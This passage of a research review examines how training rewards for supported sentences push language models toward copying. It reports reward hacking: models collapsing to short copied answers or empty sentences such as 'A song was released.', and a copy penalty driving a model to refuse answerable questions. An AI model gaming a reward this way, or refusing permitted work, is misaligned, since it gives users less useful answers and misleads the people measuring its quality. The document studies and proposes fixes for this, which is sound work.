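Authored sentences lacked support 2.3 to 4.4 times as often as copied ones, but the reward for copying depends on the difference between the two rates, not their ratio. The ratios for ClapNQ and the ambiguous questions are almost the same, yet copying gains about three times as much reward on the ambiguous questions. It gains the most on the Explain Like I'm Five questions, where the models start out writing most of the answer themselves. Copying seems least suitable for these questions because they ask for a simple explanation.

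Support checkers tend to accept text that shares words with its source, which could explain some of the gap. But the gap also appeared with two other checkers not used in the reward, in 31 of 32 comparisons. It also appears in the human labels on 131,087 sentences in RAGTruth, where 12.2% of authored sentences contained errors, compared with 1.9% of copied ones. The error rate fell steadily from 13.7% in the tenth of sentences with the least copying to 0.6% in the tenth with the most.

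Copying does reduce unsupported claims, and the reward correctly reflects this. But the reward doesn't measure whether a model has learned to write reliable sentences or is only copying sentences from its sources.

The incentive doesn't depend on the five-word rule either. The researchers sorted the authored sentences of two models into thirds by how closely each resembled a sentence in the passages. The reward's checker accepted 74.8% of the least similar third, 86.2% of the middle third and 91.4% of the most similar, so a close paraphrase is more likely to pass than a free one. Pham and colleagues attribute the difference to the checker, but less similar sentences may also contain more invented details, and these figures can't separate the two explanations.

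### Comparing answers to the same question

GRPO samples several answers to one question and calculates an advantage for each, which determines how strongly training makes the answer more or less likely:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Subtracting the group's average reward removes the effect of whatever the answers have in common, including the difficulty of the question. An answer with a reward of 0.90 becomes less likely if the group averages 0.95 on an easy question, and more likely if the group averages 0.70 on a hard one.

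Training favors copying if a model earns more reward by copying more when it answers the same question from the same passages. The correlations in the audit by Liu and colleagues don't show whether this happens, because they compare different engines and different question types.

The reward favored copying in all 16 combinations of model and question set that Pham and colleagues examined. Picking the highest-reward answer out of eight also raised the copy share, the fraction of words inside verbatim matches, in every combination. So using a support checker to choose among drafts can increase copying even without training.

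Training can increase copying even if copying doesn't cause the higher reward. GRPO reinforces all the features of an answer that earns an above-average reward. If shorter answers happened to have a larger share of copied text and to pass more often, training would make answers shorter and increase that share.

This within-question slope shows that the better-supported of two answers tends to copy more. It does not show that readers find that answer less useful, which is the other half of the trade-off.

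### One advantage for the whole answer

GRPO applies an answer's advantage to every word in it, so whether training makes a sentence more likely depends partly on the rest of the answer. Pham and colleagues give an example with two answers of three sentences each. In one answer, the passages support all three sentences, one of which is copied, so the reward is 1. In the other, the model wrote all three sentences itself and one lacks support, so the reward is 2/3. The average reward is 5/6 and the standard deviation is 1/6, which gives advantages of +1 and −1. Training therefore makes the copied sentence more likely and the two supported sentences in the other answer less likely. Deleting the unsupported sentence would raise the lower reward to 1, so the model can also increase its reward by writing less.

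The researchers counted how often this would happen in the sampled answers. About a third of the sentences would not have become more or less likely, because they came from answers whose reward equaled the group average. The table covers the remaining sentences.

| Kind of sentence | Share that GRPO would make more likely |
|---|---|
| Copied | 72.0% |
| Grounded (authored, informative and supported) | 75.5% |
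| Vacuous (authored, but follows from the question alone) | 58.8% |
| Authored and unsupported | 20.7% |

An example of a vacuous sentence is "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song.

The reward favors copying because a model that writes its own sentence risks writing an unsupported one. Going by the researchers' counts, GRPO would make 72% of copied sentences more likely, compared with 61% of sentences the model writes itself. The unsupported sentences account for this gap, since GRPO reinforces grounded sentences slightly more often than copied ones.

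Scoring each sentence separately would prevent unsupported sentences from lowering the reward for supported ones. The incentive to copy would remain, because at the rates in the worked example a copied sentence would receive an average reward of 0.96 and an authored one 0.85.

### When each source has to pass alone

A citation reward tests a sentence only against the sources cited for it. This can further discourage combining sources, depending on how the test treats several sources. Suppose a sentence correctly combines two sources, each of which supports half of it. Suppose also that a checker shown both sources would accept this sentence 85% of the time, and that the alternative, a copied sentence, would pass 96% of the time.

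| Test | Average credit for the combined sentence | Advantage of copying |
|---|---|---|
| Both sources together | 0.85 | 0.11 |
| Each source alone, with half credit for partial support | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Each source alone, with credit only for full support | 0 | 0.96 |

Under the strictest test, even a perfect writer would earn nothing for the "No" in the film answer.

Some training rewards avoid this problem. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, joined the cited passages before testing a sentence for recall. *DR Tulu* (2025), which describes how a research agent was trained, does the same and gives half credit for partial support. By contrast, the judges in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025), a shared evaluation of cited answers, looked only at the first passage cited for each sentence.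 They gave partial credit, but a sentence that needed two passages could not get full marks. The same rule would discourage such sentences if it were used as a training reward.

Testing sources separately is harmless if the test is lenient enough. For citation precision, *LongCite* (2024) requires only that each source support some key points of the statement. Its recall test considers the sources together. But like the test in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, it rates a statement as fully supported only if the statement is "almost identical" to part of the text. Taken literally, that wording favors copying even when the judge sees all the sources.

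A conclusion can also fail because the writer forgot to cite one of its sources. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) examined 230 steps in logic problems that did not follow from the premises cited for them. Of these, 191 (83%) did follow from the problem's full set of premises. A faithfulness reward could accept those 191 steps, but a citation reward would reject them. The risk grows with the number of sources. If a model cites each necessary source 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will fully cite a sentence that needs three sources only 86% of the time. *DeepScholar-Bench* reduces this risk by also counting the sources cited in neighboring sentences.

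*UTS at CheckThat! 2026* (Galat and Rizoiu, 2026) describes how one team responded to this kind of score in a fact-checking competition, where a judge model checked every cited sentence in the articles that systems wrote. The team's system built most of each article from sentences taken from the sources, each introduced by "According to" and the name of the website. It put one link after each sentence to avoid "precision-dilution", the risk that one of several linked pages might not support the sentence. These templated articles came second among 11 teams and scored higher overall than articles written entirely by a language model. The language models also made formatting mistakes and matched the human-written reference articles less well, so support was not the only reason they scored lower.

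### Adding usefulness to the reward

Copying may lose its advantage once a reward includes usefulness. If w is the weight on support, the combined reward is:

w × support + (1 − w) × usefulness

Suppose a copied answer scores 0.96 on support and 0.70 on usefulness, while a synthesized answer scores 0.85 on both. The synthesized answer earns 0.85 at any weight. The copied answer earns:

0.96w + 0.70(1 − w) = 0.70 + 0.26w

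This exceeds 0.85 only when w is greater than 0.15 ÷ 0.26, or about 58%. In general, copying wins when the weight on support is greater than:

usefulness gap ÷ (usefulness gap + support gap)

The usefulness scores are invented, and the threshold is sensitive to both the usefulness gap and the support gap. If the usefulness gap stays the same, the threshold above which copying earns the higher reward is about 42% with the support gap measured on the Explain Like I'm Five questions and 77% with the one measured on ClapNQ.

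A usefulness score that hardly varies has little influence on the total reward, whatever its official weight. In the 2023 audit, the most and least useful engines were 0.28 points apart on a scale from 1 to 5, which is 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. If that were the usefulness gap between synthesis and copying, and the support gap were still 0.11, copying would earn the higher reward whenever support had more than 39% of the weight, so an equal split would still favor copying.

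A mixed answer can score higher than a fully copied or fully synthesized one. An answer with nine copied sentences and one conclusion in the model's own words would have a support score of 0.949, only 0.011 below that of the copied answer. If the conclusion raises usefulness to 0.85, the mixed answer beats the synthesized one at any weight on support above zero. It also beats the copied one unless support has more than about 93% of the weight. Such an answer may be realistic for the film question, but less so for a third-grader who can't understand the quotations.

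Huang and colleagues used a reward that gave citation recall, citation precision and correctness the same nominal weight. When they removed correctness from the reward, citation scores rose slightly and correctness fell slightly on both sets of questions with long answers. But their measure of correctness counts known facts in the answer, and a copied passage can contain those facts without being clear or concise. Adding correctness to a reward therefore doesn't necessarily favor synthesis.

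### Other ways to remove the incentive

If authored sentences passed as often as copied ones, the gap in the formula would be zero and copying would earn no extra reward. The gap may be smaller for better models. On the ambiguous questions, it was 18.5 points for Llama-3.2-3B and 11.1 for Qwen3.5-9B. Pham and colleagues did not test larger models.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so a small gap in reward can create as much pressure as a large one. Two answers with rewards of 0.98 and 0.99 get almost the same advantages as two with rewards of 0.5 and 1. Even a tiny gap could therefore matter if the answers differed in little else.

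A checker that accepted valid inferences would remove the part of the gap caused by checker mistakes. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), researchers checked a language model's verdicts on 80 claims by hand. The model had wrongly rejected two, both of which combined information from several parts of the text, and wrongly accepted three. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) describes a checker that rejected a correct statement about someone's daily earnings because of an arithmetic error, and accepted an unsupported claim about a football match because the wording matched the source. These are too few cases to estimate how often checkers reject valid synthesis. The human labels from RAGTruth suggest that a perfect checker would still find a gap, since authored sentences contained more errors.

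Developers can also give credit for covering the question. *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) breaks a complex question into simple requirements that a search agent must meet with correctly cited facts, and the agent must also connect those facts to its final answer. Under such a reward, a copied sentence about biological evolution would earn nothing on a question about society, even if its source fully supported it. Relevant quotations could still meet many of the requirements. For the film question, they would establish both directors' nationalities, and the model would have to add the "No" only if the reward also required a conclusion.

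## What happened when models were trained on such rewards

Training runs confirm only part of the argument that a reward for supported sentences favors copying. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Qwen3.5-9B was trained on such a reward and dropped almost everything except short copied passages. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same reward, hardly copied and instead wrote sentences with too little content to be wrong. Training did much less damage in other experiments, partly because they added up the reward differently or also rewarded relevance.

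### Copied sentences and empty ones

Pham and colleagues trained the models on 3,689 questions from RAGTruth and from ASQA, the set of ambiguous factual questions in the ALCE benchmark. They trained with GRPO, which compared eight answers to each question. They prompted the models to answer in their own words, without citation markers. They rewarded faithfulness, so the results may not carry over to citation rewards.

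The table shows Qwen3.5-9B's results on ASQA questions it had not seen in training. The vacuous share is the percentage of its supported authored sentences that the checker also accepts when given only the question. Exact match is the percentage of known short answers that appear in the response.

| Training | Reward | Copy share | Words per answer | Vacuous share | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
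| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5 |
| Plain GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8 |
| GRPO with KL and copy penalties | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8 |
| DPO, pairs matched for copying | 90.4 | 44.9% | 60 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 43.8 |

Plain GRPO brought the reward close to its maximum, but the answers got worse. They became shorter, mostly in the first quarter of training, and by the end 81% of them contained no authored sentence. ASQA questions have several correct answers, depending on how one reads them, and a 14-word response has little room for more than one.

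Copy share rose even though the model copied less text, because the rest of the answer shrank more. Multiplying copy share by answer length gives roughly 29 copied words per answer before training and 10 afterwards, while the other words fell from about 45 to 4.

Llama-3.1-8B raised its reward by writing vague sentences rather than copying. Under plain GRPO, its reward rose from 87.3 to 99.8, but its copy share fell from 45.5% to 4.6% and its exact match from 35.2 to 0.5. Its most frequent sentences were "A film was made." and "A song was released." Such sentences almost never fail the support check, so copying would have added almost nothing to the reward. With one run per model, it is hard to predict which of the two shortcuts another model would learn.

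### What the penalties changed

The KL penalty kept Qwen's copy share where it had been. But the answers still became shorter and emptier, and refusals more than doubled.

The copy penalty subtracts a multiple of the answer's copy share from the reward. Pham and colleagues set the multiple for each model to the measured gap between the support rates of copied and authored sentences, so that copying would not raise the reward on average. With this penalty, Qwen copied much less but declined to answer almost two-thirds of the questions. A typical response was "The provided passages do not contain the answer to this question." The reward could have reached 92.0 only if the checker counted most of these refusals as supported.

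A refusal is correct when the passages don't contain the answer. Across all the models and question sets in the study, 85% of refusals before training were correct. Under the copy penalty, 47% of refusals were for questions that the passages answered at least in part.

Pham and colleagues used GRPO's default strength for the KL penalty. They argue that a stronger penalty would reduce both the shortcuts and the gain in reward, but they didn't test this.

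Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trained the model to prefer the better-supported answer in each pair, also raised the copy share, even when the two answers in a pair had nearly the same copy share. But training on these matched pairs made the answers shorter too. By the same estimate as above, they contained about 27 copied words, compared with 29 before training.

### Giving credit only for authored sentences

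Pham and colleagues propose a different signal, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), which gives every sentence its own credit between 0 and 1. A copied or vacuous sentence gets 0. For any other sentence, the credit depends on the probability p that the checker assigns to the passages supporting it:

credit = 1 + log₂ p, if p is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise

A sentence with a probability of 0.6 gets a credit of 0.26, and one with a probability of 0.9 gets 0.85. Pass-or-fail scoring would give both sentences the same credit.

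ASC then compares the sentence with all the other sentences in the eight answers to the same question:

advantage = (credit − average credit) ÷ standard deviation of the credits

In the earlier example of two three-sentence answers, GRPO reinforced a copied sentence and penalized two supported ones that the model had written itself. Under ASC, if the checker is certain about the supported sentences, the four grounded sentences have a credit of 1, and the copied one and the unsupported one have a credit of 0. The average is 0.67 and the standard deviation is 0.47, so the advantages are:

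(1 − 0.67) ÷ 0.47 ≈ 0.71 for the four grounded sentences

(0 − 0.67) ÷ 0.47 ≈ −1.41 for the copied one and the unsupported one

Training now makes all four grounded sentences more likely, whichever answer they come from.

### Results on four models and five question sets

The researchers trained four models and tested each on five question sets, three of which were not used in training. They also tried a plain sentence reward, which compares sentences as ASC does but gives full credit to any supported sentence, even if it is copied.

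The table shows their results averaged over the models and question sets. A judge model, Gemma-4-31B, decided which authored sentences were errors, and a checker not used in training counted the supported ones. Gemma and a second judge, Mistral-Small-3.2, also compared whole answers with those from before training. A tie counts as half a win.

| Training | Errors among authored sentences | Supported authored sentences per answer | Copy share | Words per answer | Refusals | Wins against the original model (Gemma, Mistral) |
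|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 1.6 | 34% | 76 | 5% | |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 9% | 1.4 | 35% | 61 | 19% | 44%, 43% |
| GRPO with KL and copy penalties | 9% | 1.5 | 15% | 48 | 31% | 35%, 31% |
| Sentence reward | 8% | 1.6 | 39% | 76 | 6% | 50%, 48% |
| ASC | 9% | 2.3 | 24% | 83 | 1% | 51%, 49% |

All four methods reduced errors by similar amounts. Only ASC also led the models to write more supported sentences of their own, in every combination of model and question set. The median increase was 46%. Both judges rated its answers about equal to the original ones, and exact match on ASQA stayed within a point of its starting value.

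The penalties did the most harm on the Explain Like I'm Five questions and a set written by experts, where a model has to compose an answer because the passages rarely contain a ready-made one. When trained with the copy penalty, Qwen3.5-9B declined to answer about 95% of these questions.

All these runs used the same training questions, checker and settings, so the results suggest that the drift came from the design of the training signal. The sentence-reward run differed from the KL run only in scoring and comparing sentences instead of whole answers, yet the average length went back to 76 words and refusals fell from 19% to 6%. The judges preferred ASC's answers to those from the sentence-reward run only 51% to 52% of the time. Much of the harm therefore seems to come from giving a whole answer one score. The incentive to copy remained, but it raised the copy share by only about 5 points.

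On Qwen3.5-9B, removing the copy test from ASC raised the average copy share from 22% to 33%, which was higher than before training. Removing the test for vacuous sentences raised the error rate on the expert questions from 3.7% to 7.5%.

The judge's error rates are low because only sentences it rejected with near certainty counted as errors. People found more errors and a somewhat smaller improvement. Two annotators checked one authored sentence from each model's answer to each of 250 Explain Like I'm Five questions, without knowing which model had written it. They found 33.2% of the original Llama-3.1-8B's sentences unsupported and 24.8% after ASC, a reduction of about 25%. The judge found a 38% reduction for this model on the same question set.

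The annotators also compared whole answers. They preferred ASC's answer in 22 of 75 pairs and the original in 12, and called the rest ties. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 12% of the time. ASC won 28 pairs and lost 14 against GRPO with the KL penalty, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

These comparisons can't show whether readers dislike copying, because both judges and annotators had instructions to treat quotation as neither a merit nor a fault. In a separate test, the judges compared sentences copied verbatim from the passages with a model's paraphrases of them. Gemma preferred the copied version 47% of the time and Mistral 63%.

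### Paraphrase instead of synthesis

A close paraphrase passes ASC's copy test, which detects only verbatim runs of words. One passage describes Linux as "very much like UNIX" and says that it has become very popular. Qwen's answer before training keeps the first phrase. After ASC training, its answer says that Linux is "very similar to UNIX" and has "gained significant popularity". This wording counts as authored even though it tells the reader nothing new.

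Pham and colleagues found no sign that the models had learned to paraphrase more closely. Authored sentences were about as similar to the nearest passage sentence as before training, and near-copies became rarer in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and question set.

But ASC doesn't reward synthesis either. A sentence that rewords one passage can get as much reward as one that draws a conclusion from three, and it is probably more likely to pass the checker. A system trained with ASC could therefore produce paraphrases like GPT-4's, which took longer to check than quotations and were often no more useful.

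ASC also rarely refuses to answer, because a refusal earns no credit. On questions the original model had rightly declined, ASC's answers won only 32% of comparisons with the refusal.

The paper is a recent preprint, and each baseline result comes from a single training run. Models with more than 9 billion parameters may respond differently.

### Other rewards and their effects

Three other groups trained models on related rewards. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) rewarded one-sentence news summaries when a checker found that the article supported them. Huang and colleagues rewarded supported citations together with correct answers. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) had a model answer from memory and used web searches to check its claims.

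The table compares each model before and after training. Huang and colleagues' figures come from a set of expert questions they did not use in training, and their "before" model had already been trained to imitate ChatGPT's cited answers.

| Experiment | Support | Length | Copying | Other quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roit and colleagues | 63.9% to 94.7% | 21.7 to 17.7 words | 68.9% to 75.0% of words also in the article | Summaries that raters found salient: 61.6% to 78.0% |
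| Huang and colleagues | 51.3% to 66.1% | 3.4 to 2.9 sentences | Not measured | Factual claims: 83.5% to 83.8% |
| Chen and colleagues, support only | 45.0% to 69.7% | 45.6 to 40.1 claims | No passages to copy | Wins against the original model: 43.5% |
| Chen and colleagues, with relevance | 45.0% to 68.1% | 45.6 to 39.8 claims | No passages to copy | Wins against the original model: 54.4% |

None of these models collapsed as Qwen did under plain GRPO. Roit and colleagues looked for copying and found little. The summaries shared more words with their articles after training, but mostly single words. Based on an estimate from the two overlap measures they report, a matching word belonged to a run of about 1.15 words before training and 1.3 afterwards. Some of the extra overlap may also be a good sign, because removing an invented name that is not in the article raises the percentage of shared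 words.

The summaries did become less specific. The researchers examined 60 summaries whose changes during training reversed the checker's verdict, usually from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them, the model had removed a detail. For example, one summary stopped mentioning that two people had been arrested "on suspicion of manslaughter". In another 13, the model had used a broader phrase, such as saying that astronauts "returned to Earth" instead of "landed in Florida".

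Raters still liked the new summaries better. The percentage they found concise rose from 35% to 61%, and the percentage they considered fully supported rose from 27.3% to 56.6%. Support and quality probably improved together because support started so low. The original model had learned from XSum's unreliable reference summaries, so its summaries contained many invented details that training could remove. Qwen started with 87.1% support, as measured by its own checker, so it had much less to gain from removing such details.

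Roit and colleagues also varied the strength of the KL penalty. When they doubled its weight and sampled less randomly, the summaries stayed at 20.1 words, but the checker accepted only 83.2% of them. With the stronger penalty, summary length barely changed for the models with 770 million and 11 billion parameters, but a model with 220 million parameters wrote summaries about half as long as the references.

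Of the three experiments, only the one by Huang and colleagues tests citations. On ASQA, training raised citation precision from 68.0% to 76.3% and correctness from 35.6 to 40.1. On the Explain Like I'm Five questions, precision rose from 45.7% to 60.2%, while correctness fell from 12.0 to 11.5.

Their answers did not shrink even without correctness in the reward. They averaged 56 tokens on ASQA, compared with 51 when the reward included it, and 84 compared with 83 on the Explain Like I'm Five questions. (On questions that ask for a list, however, correctness fell from 17.5 to 12.6.) The arithmetic of the reward may explain why length held up. It adds 0.2 for every supported sentence and subtracts 0.2 for every unsupported one. A sentence with a 70% chance of support is therefore worth writing:

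0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.08

By contrast, if the reward is the share of supported sentences and 90% of the rest of the answer is supported, adding the same sentence lowers the expected reward. The gentler training method may also have helped. In this comparison, the researchers generated several versions of each sentence and trained the model to imitate the best ones.

Huang and colleagues noticed that the answers had become more extractive, but they didn't measure copying. They also checked 30 answers from their best model for citation errors. Their percentages correspond to 19 errors, of which 10 distorted a single passage and 2 wrongly connected several passages.

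Chen and colleagues show that rewarding supported claims can cause problems even when the model has nothing to copy. An answer with one true claim has the same perfect precision as one with fifty, so a model can improve its score by saying less. It can also improve its score by changing the subject. When the researchers asked an early model who Leon Wildes was, it answered that he was an immigration attorney and then listed facts about immigration law.

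They therefore added terms for detail and relevance:

reward = F ÷ (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × W

F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. W is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to the original model's, and 0 otherwise. λ and μ are the weights of the last two terms.

The 1 in the first denominator prevents division by zero, but it also discourages very short answers. One true claim scores 0.5, and ten score 0.91. This may be why the first term alone didn't make the answers less detailed in the tests. The average number of supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0, but the judge preferred the new answers only 43.5% of the time. Adding the term for detail raised the average to 38.3 and lowered the win rate to 36.9%, because the model included more true statements that had little to do with the question.

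The relevance term was much more effective. With a weight of 0.1, it raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4% and reduced precision by only 1.6 points. GPT-4o judged the wins, and no human raters checked the results. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also adds a reward for general quality, but it penalizes excessive length as well.

### Training a model to copy more

In *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) treat copying as the goal. They also start from RAGTruth, where the models that copied more made fewer unsupported claims. Their main concern is medicine, where a doctor may know too little about a rare disease to notice that an answer departs from its source, and patients often consult a model without a doctor's help.

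Researchers first used prompts to produce answers with a lot of copied text. One method put relevant source sentences in order without adding anything, and another allowed short transitions between them. In a third, one model wrote a draft and another repeatedly prompted revisions until the answer contained enough copied text and still read well.

The revised drafts gave the best balance between support and naturalness. On RAGTruth, one checker gave Mistral-7B's ordinary answers a support score of 69.6, the revised drafts 82.2 and the ordered sentences 91.3. Perplexity, a language-model measure of how unnatural a text is, was 65.6 for the ordered sentences, 19.5 for the ordinary answers and 18.5 for the revised drafts.

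The researchers then used DPO on only 365 examples to train models to prefer such answers. On FaithEval, which tests whether a model follows the text it receives, their version of Llama-3-8B answered 92.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 80.2% for the best competing method. For two other models, the leads were 12.2 and 24.5 percentage points.

Copying may not be the only reason for these gains. FaithEval supplied 241 of the training questions. The test excluded these, but the competing methods were not trained on any FaithEval questions. The preferred training responses also ended with the correct answer, while some rejected responses copied just as heavily but ended with a wrong one. A fairer test would train another model to prefer paraphrases, using the same questions and final answers.

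The passages in this part of FaithEval also deliberately contain false information, and the answer scored as correct is the one that agrees with them. A high score shows that the model follows its source, which is useful for summarizing a patient's records but risky for a search engine that retrieves unreliable pages. The main results measure accuracy and support, so they don't show whether readers find the copied answers useful.

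Verbatim text is useful for some tasks, such as searching legal documents and patient histories, where Worledge and colleagues recommend quotation. Pham and colleagues suggest that a plain faithfulness reward is enough for these tasks, but their results make this doubtful, since the reward led Qwen to write 14-word answers and Llama to write "A song was released." Long and colleagues' method seems better suited, because they selected their training answers for relevance and fluency as well as copying. A system for quoting sources should also put the copied words in quotation marks, so readers know the wording is exact.

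## Evidence from search and research agents

A search agent decides what to look up, reads the results and searches again, sometimes dozens of times, before it answers. A research agent does the same and then writes a long report. In most of the training experiments described so far, researchers gave the model a set of passages, so it could raise its support score only by changing what it wrote. An agent can also raise it by changing what it reads. Its reward usually has several terms, and the largest is often for a correct final answer.

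Comparisons of research agents show no clear conflict between accurate citations and good reports. In one training experiment, rewarding cited facts led to more correct answers and better reports, as judged by a model. But these studies didn't measure copying, so they can't show whether rewarding support leads agents to reduce their answers to short copied passages, as it did with Qwen3.5-9B.

### Two scores for 16 systems

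*DeepResearch Bench* has 100 research tasks written by specialists, half in English and half in Chinese. A Gemini model scored each report for comprehensiveness, insight, readability and how well it followed the instructions. It scored a reference report in the same way, and the two totals give the quality score:

quality = 100 × report's total ÷ (report's total + reference's total)

A report as good as the reference scores 50. Citation accuracy is the percentage of cited statements that the cited page supports, with each page checked separately.

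| System | Report quality | Citation accuracy | Supported citations per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 48.9 | 81.4% | 111.2 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 47.0 | 78.0% | 40.8 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 42.3 | 90.2% | 31.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 40.7 | 93.7% | 32.5 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 40.2 | 83.6% | 8.2 |
| Perplexity Sonar Reasoning Pro | 40.2 | 39.4% | 8.4 |
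| Perplexity Sonar Reasoning | 40.2 | 48.7% | 11.3 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 38.9 | 78.7% | 14.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 35.1 | 81.8% | 32.9 |
| GPT-4o with search | 35.1 | 88.4% | 4.8 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 34.5 | 74.4% | 8.7 |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 33.5 | 87.8% | 4.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 32.4 | 81.9% | 31.1 |
| GPT-4o mini with search | 31.6 | 85.0% | 5.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with search | 30.3 | 84.6% | 4.4 |
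| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 28.5 | 94.0% | 9.8 |

Across all 16 systems, quality and citation accuracy correlate at −0.26 (95% interval −0.67 to 0.27). The correlation has the same sign as the −0.96 in the 2023 audit, but it is much weaker and could easily be zero. Citation accuracy has almost the same correlation (−0.25) with the insight score alone, which should depend most on synthesis.

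Across the four research agents (the top three systems and Grok Deeper Search), the correlation is −0.61. With only four points, a correlation at least this strong would occur by chance about 39% of the time. Across the other 12 systems, the correlation is −0.57, but it weakens to −0.11 without Perplexity's two reasoning models.

Comparing products from the same company removes some of the differences between systems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reports scored 12.2 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, and Gemini's research agent scored 13.8 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro with search. Citation accuracy stayed almost the same in both cases. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 each scored higher than their mini versions on both measures.

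Only Perplexity's reasoning models fit the trade-off. Sonar Reasoning scored 5.6 points higher than Sonar on report quality but 26 points lower on citation accuracy. Sonar Reasoning Pro scored only 1.3 points higher than Sonar Pro on quality and 39 points lower on accuracy. Perplexity's own research agent beat both reasoning models on both measures, so better reports didn't require less accurate citations in the company's products. All 16 systems date from mid-2025 or earlier, and current ones may show a different pattern.

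Citation accuracy excludes statements without a citation, so it resembles precision more than recall. GPT-4.1's reports averaged 4.4 supported citations, and its 88% accuracy covers only the cited statements. A long report can also have high citation accuracy and still contain many unsupported citations. The Gemini agent's figures imply about 137 checked citations per report, 25 of them unsupported. The same estimate for Perplexity's agent is about 35 citations, 3 of them unsupported.

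### Does the quality score depend on citations?

The researchers cleaned up the citation formatting before the judge model read the reports, because long or complex citations could affect its scores. Quality scores still correlated at 0.67 with the number of supported citations, and at 0.53 without the Gemini agent, which had far more supported citations than any other system. A report that covers more of the subject has more to cite, so this correlation doesn't show that the judge rewarded citations themselves.

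The judge could also have favored the Gemini agent because the judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro and the reference reports came from an agent built on the same model. Human ratings somewhat reduce this concern. On the 50 Chinese tasks, specialists rated the reports of four agents. The judge agreed with the specialists about which of two reports was better 71.3% of the time, while the specialists agreed with one another 68.4% of the time.

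Other benchmarks mix citation scores with quality scores. According to *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), ResearchQA, a benchmark of 21,400 research questions, includes citation checks in its scoring criteria. A system with better citations would then get a higher quality score even if its text were no more useful, which could hide a trade-off.

Unlike the original benchmark, DeepResearch Bench II doesn't score citation accuracy. According to *A Tale of Two Graphs* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), it instead measures how much of the required information a report contains. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) argues that scoring only the final report reveals too little about how an agent searched and reasoned.

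*CompareDR* (2026) would make a better test of synthesis. Its judge may combine evidence from several sources, but it counts a source that covers only one part of a claim as partial support. It also judges whether the report's own citations support a claim separately from whether the claim is true, so a good source that the report didn't cite can't make up for a bad citation. These rules would allow credit for a conclusion drawn from two pages together, whereas *DeepResearch Bench* checks each page separately.

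Some papers on new agents, including *O-Researcher* (2026), which describes an agent trained with reinforcement learning, use both of the original scores. Combining such results into a larger table would be risky because scores for the same product change. Grok Deeper Search scores 40.2 for quality in the original paper but 38.2 in a later table that Zhang and colleagues took from the benchmark's leaderboard. That difference is larger than the gap between many neighboring systems.

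### A reward for connected evidence

Companies rarely disclose how they trained their products, so comparing those products can't show what a citation reward does. Zhang and colleagues trained agents with and without such a reward, which they call citation-aware rubric rewards (CaRR).

Their training questions are puzzles with short answers. One asks who took over a scenic road along an international river in the early 1970s (the St. Lawrence Parks Commission). The clues to the road begin with a charity that raises money for three health organizations, one of which is a hospital whose name suggests "God's guesthouse", in a city famous for its stone buildings. They then continue through a bus station and a highway.

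Before training, a language model splits each puzzle into single facts and replaces the unknown names with placeholders, as in "X raises money for three health organizations". The reward then takes three steps:

1. A judge model checks whether the agent's final response names the people, places or organizations behind the placeholders. A fact stays in the running only if the response names everything in it.
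2. The judge fills in those names and checks each remaining fact against the text the agent retrieved from its cited pages. The pages count together, so a fact can draw on several of them.
3. A program starts from the agent's final answer and looks for a chain of supported facts, each sharing a name with the next. Facts that don't connect to the answer earn nothing.

The evidence score is the number of facts that pass all three steps, divided by the total number of facts in the puzzle. The full reward also depends on whether the answer is correct (1 if it is, 0 if not):

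reward = 0.7 × correct + 0.3 × correct × (evidence score ÷ best evidence score in the group)

The group is the set of responses sampled for the same question. Suppose a puzzle has ten facts, and the best response is correct and connects eight of them. That response earns 1. Another correct response that connects four earns 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, and any wrong answer earns 0. Citations therefore affect only how correct answers rank against each other.

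This design removes the direct incentive to copy, because CaRR checks facts written in advance rather than the answer's own sentences. An agent gets the same credit whether it quotes a page or paraphrases it, as long as it gives the necessary names and cites the right sources.

The reward favors synthesis only in a limited sense, because the agent has to find facts on different pages that fit together but can list them one by one. In the puzzle about the road, the agent trained with CaRR identified the city as Kingston, Ontario, and gave a cited explanation in seven numbered parts. The agent trained only to give correct answers also got the right answer, but it guessed in its reasoning that the city was Ottawa or St. Paul, and its short response cited only the highway and the road. The longer response is easier to verify in full, though someone who only wanted the name might prefer the shorter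 one.

CaRR also doesn't check whether each citation is in the right place. An agent can attach a page to the wrong sentence and still get credit, because the judge looks at all cited pages together. Irrelevant citations don't lower the reward either, although the judge considers at most 20 pages. The reward could therefore improve an agent's evidence without improving the precision of the citations a reader sees.

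### What the citation reward changed

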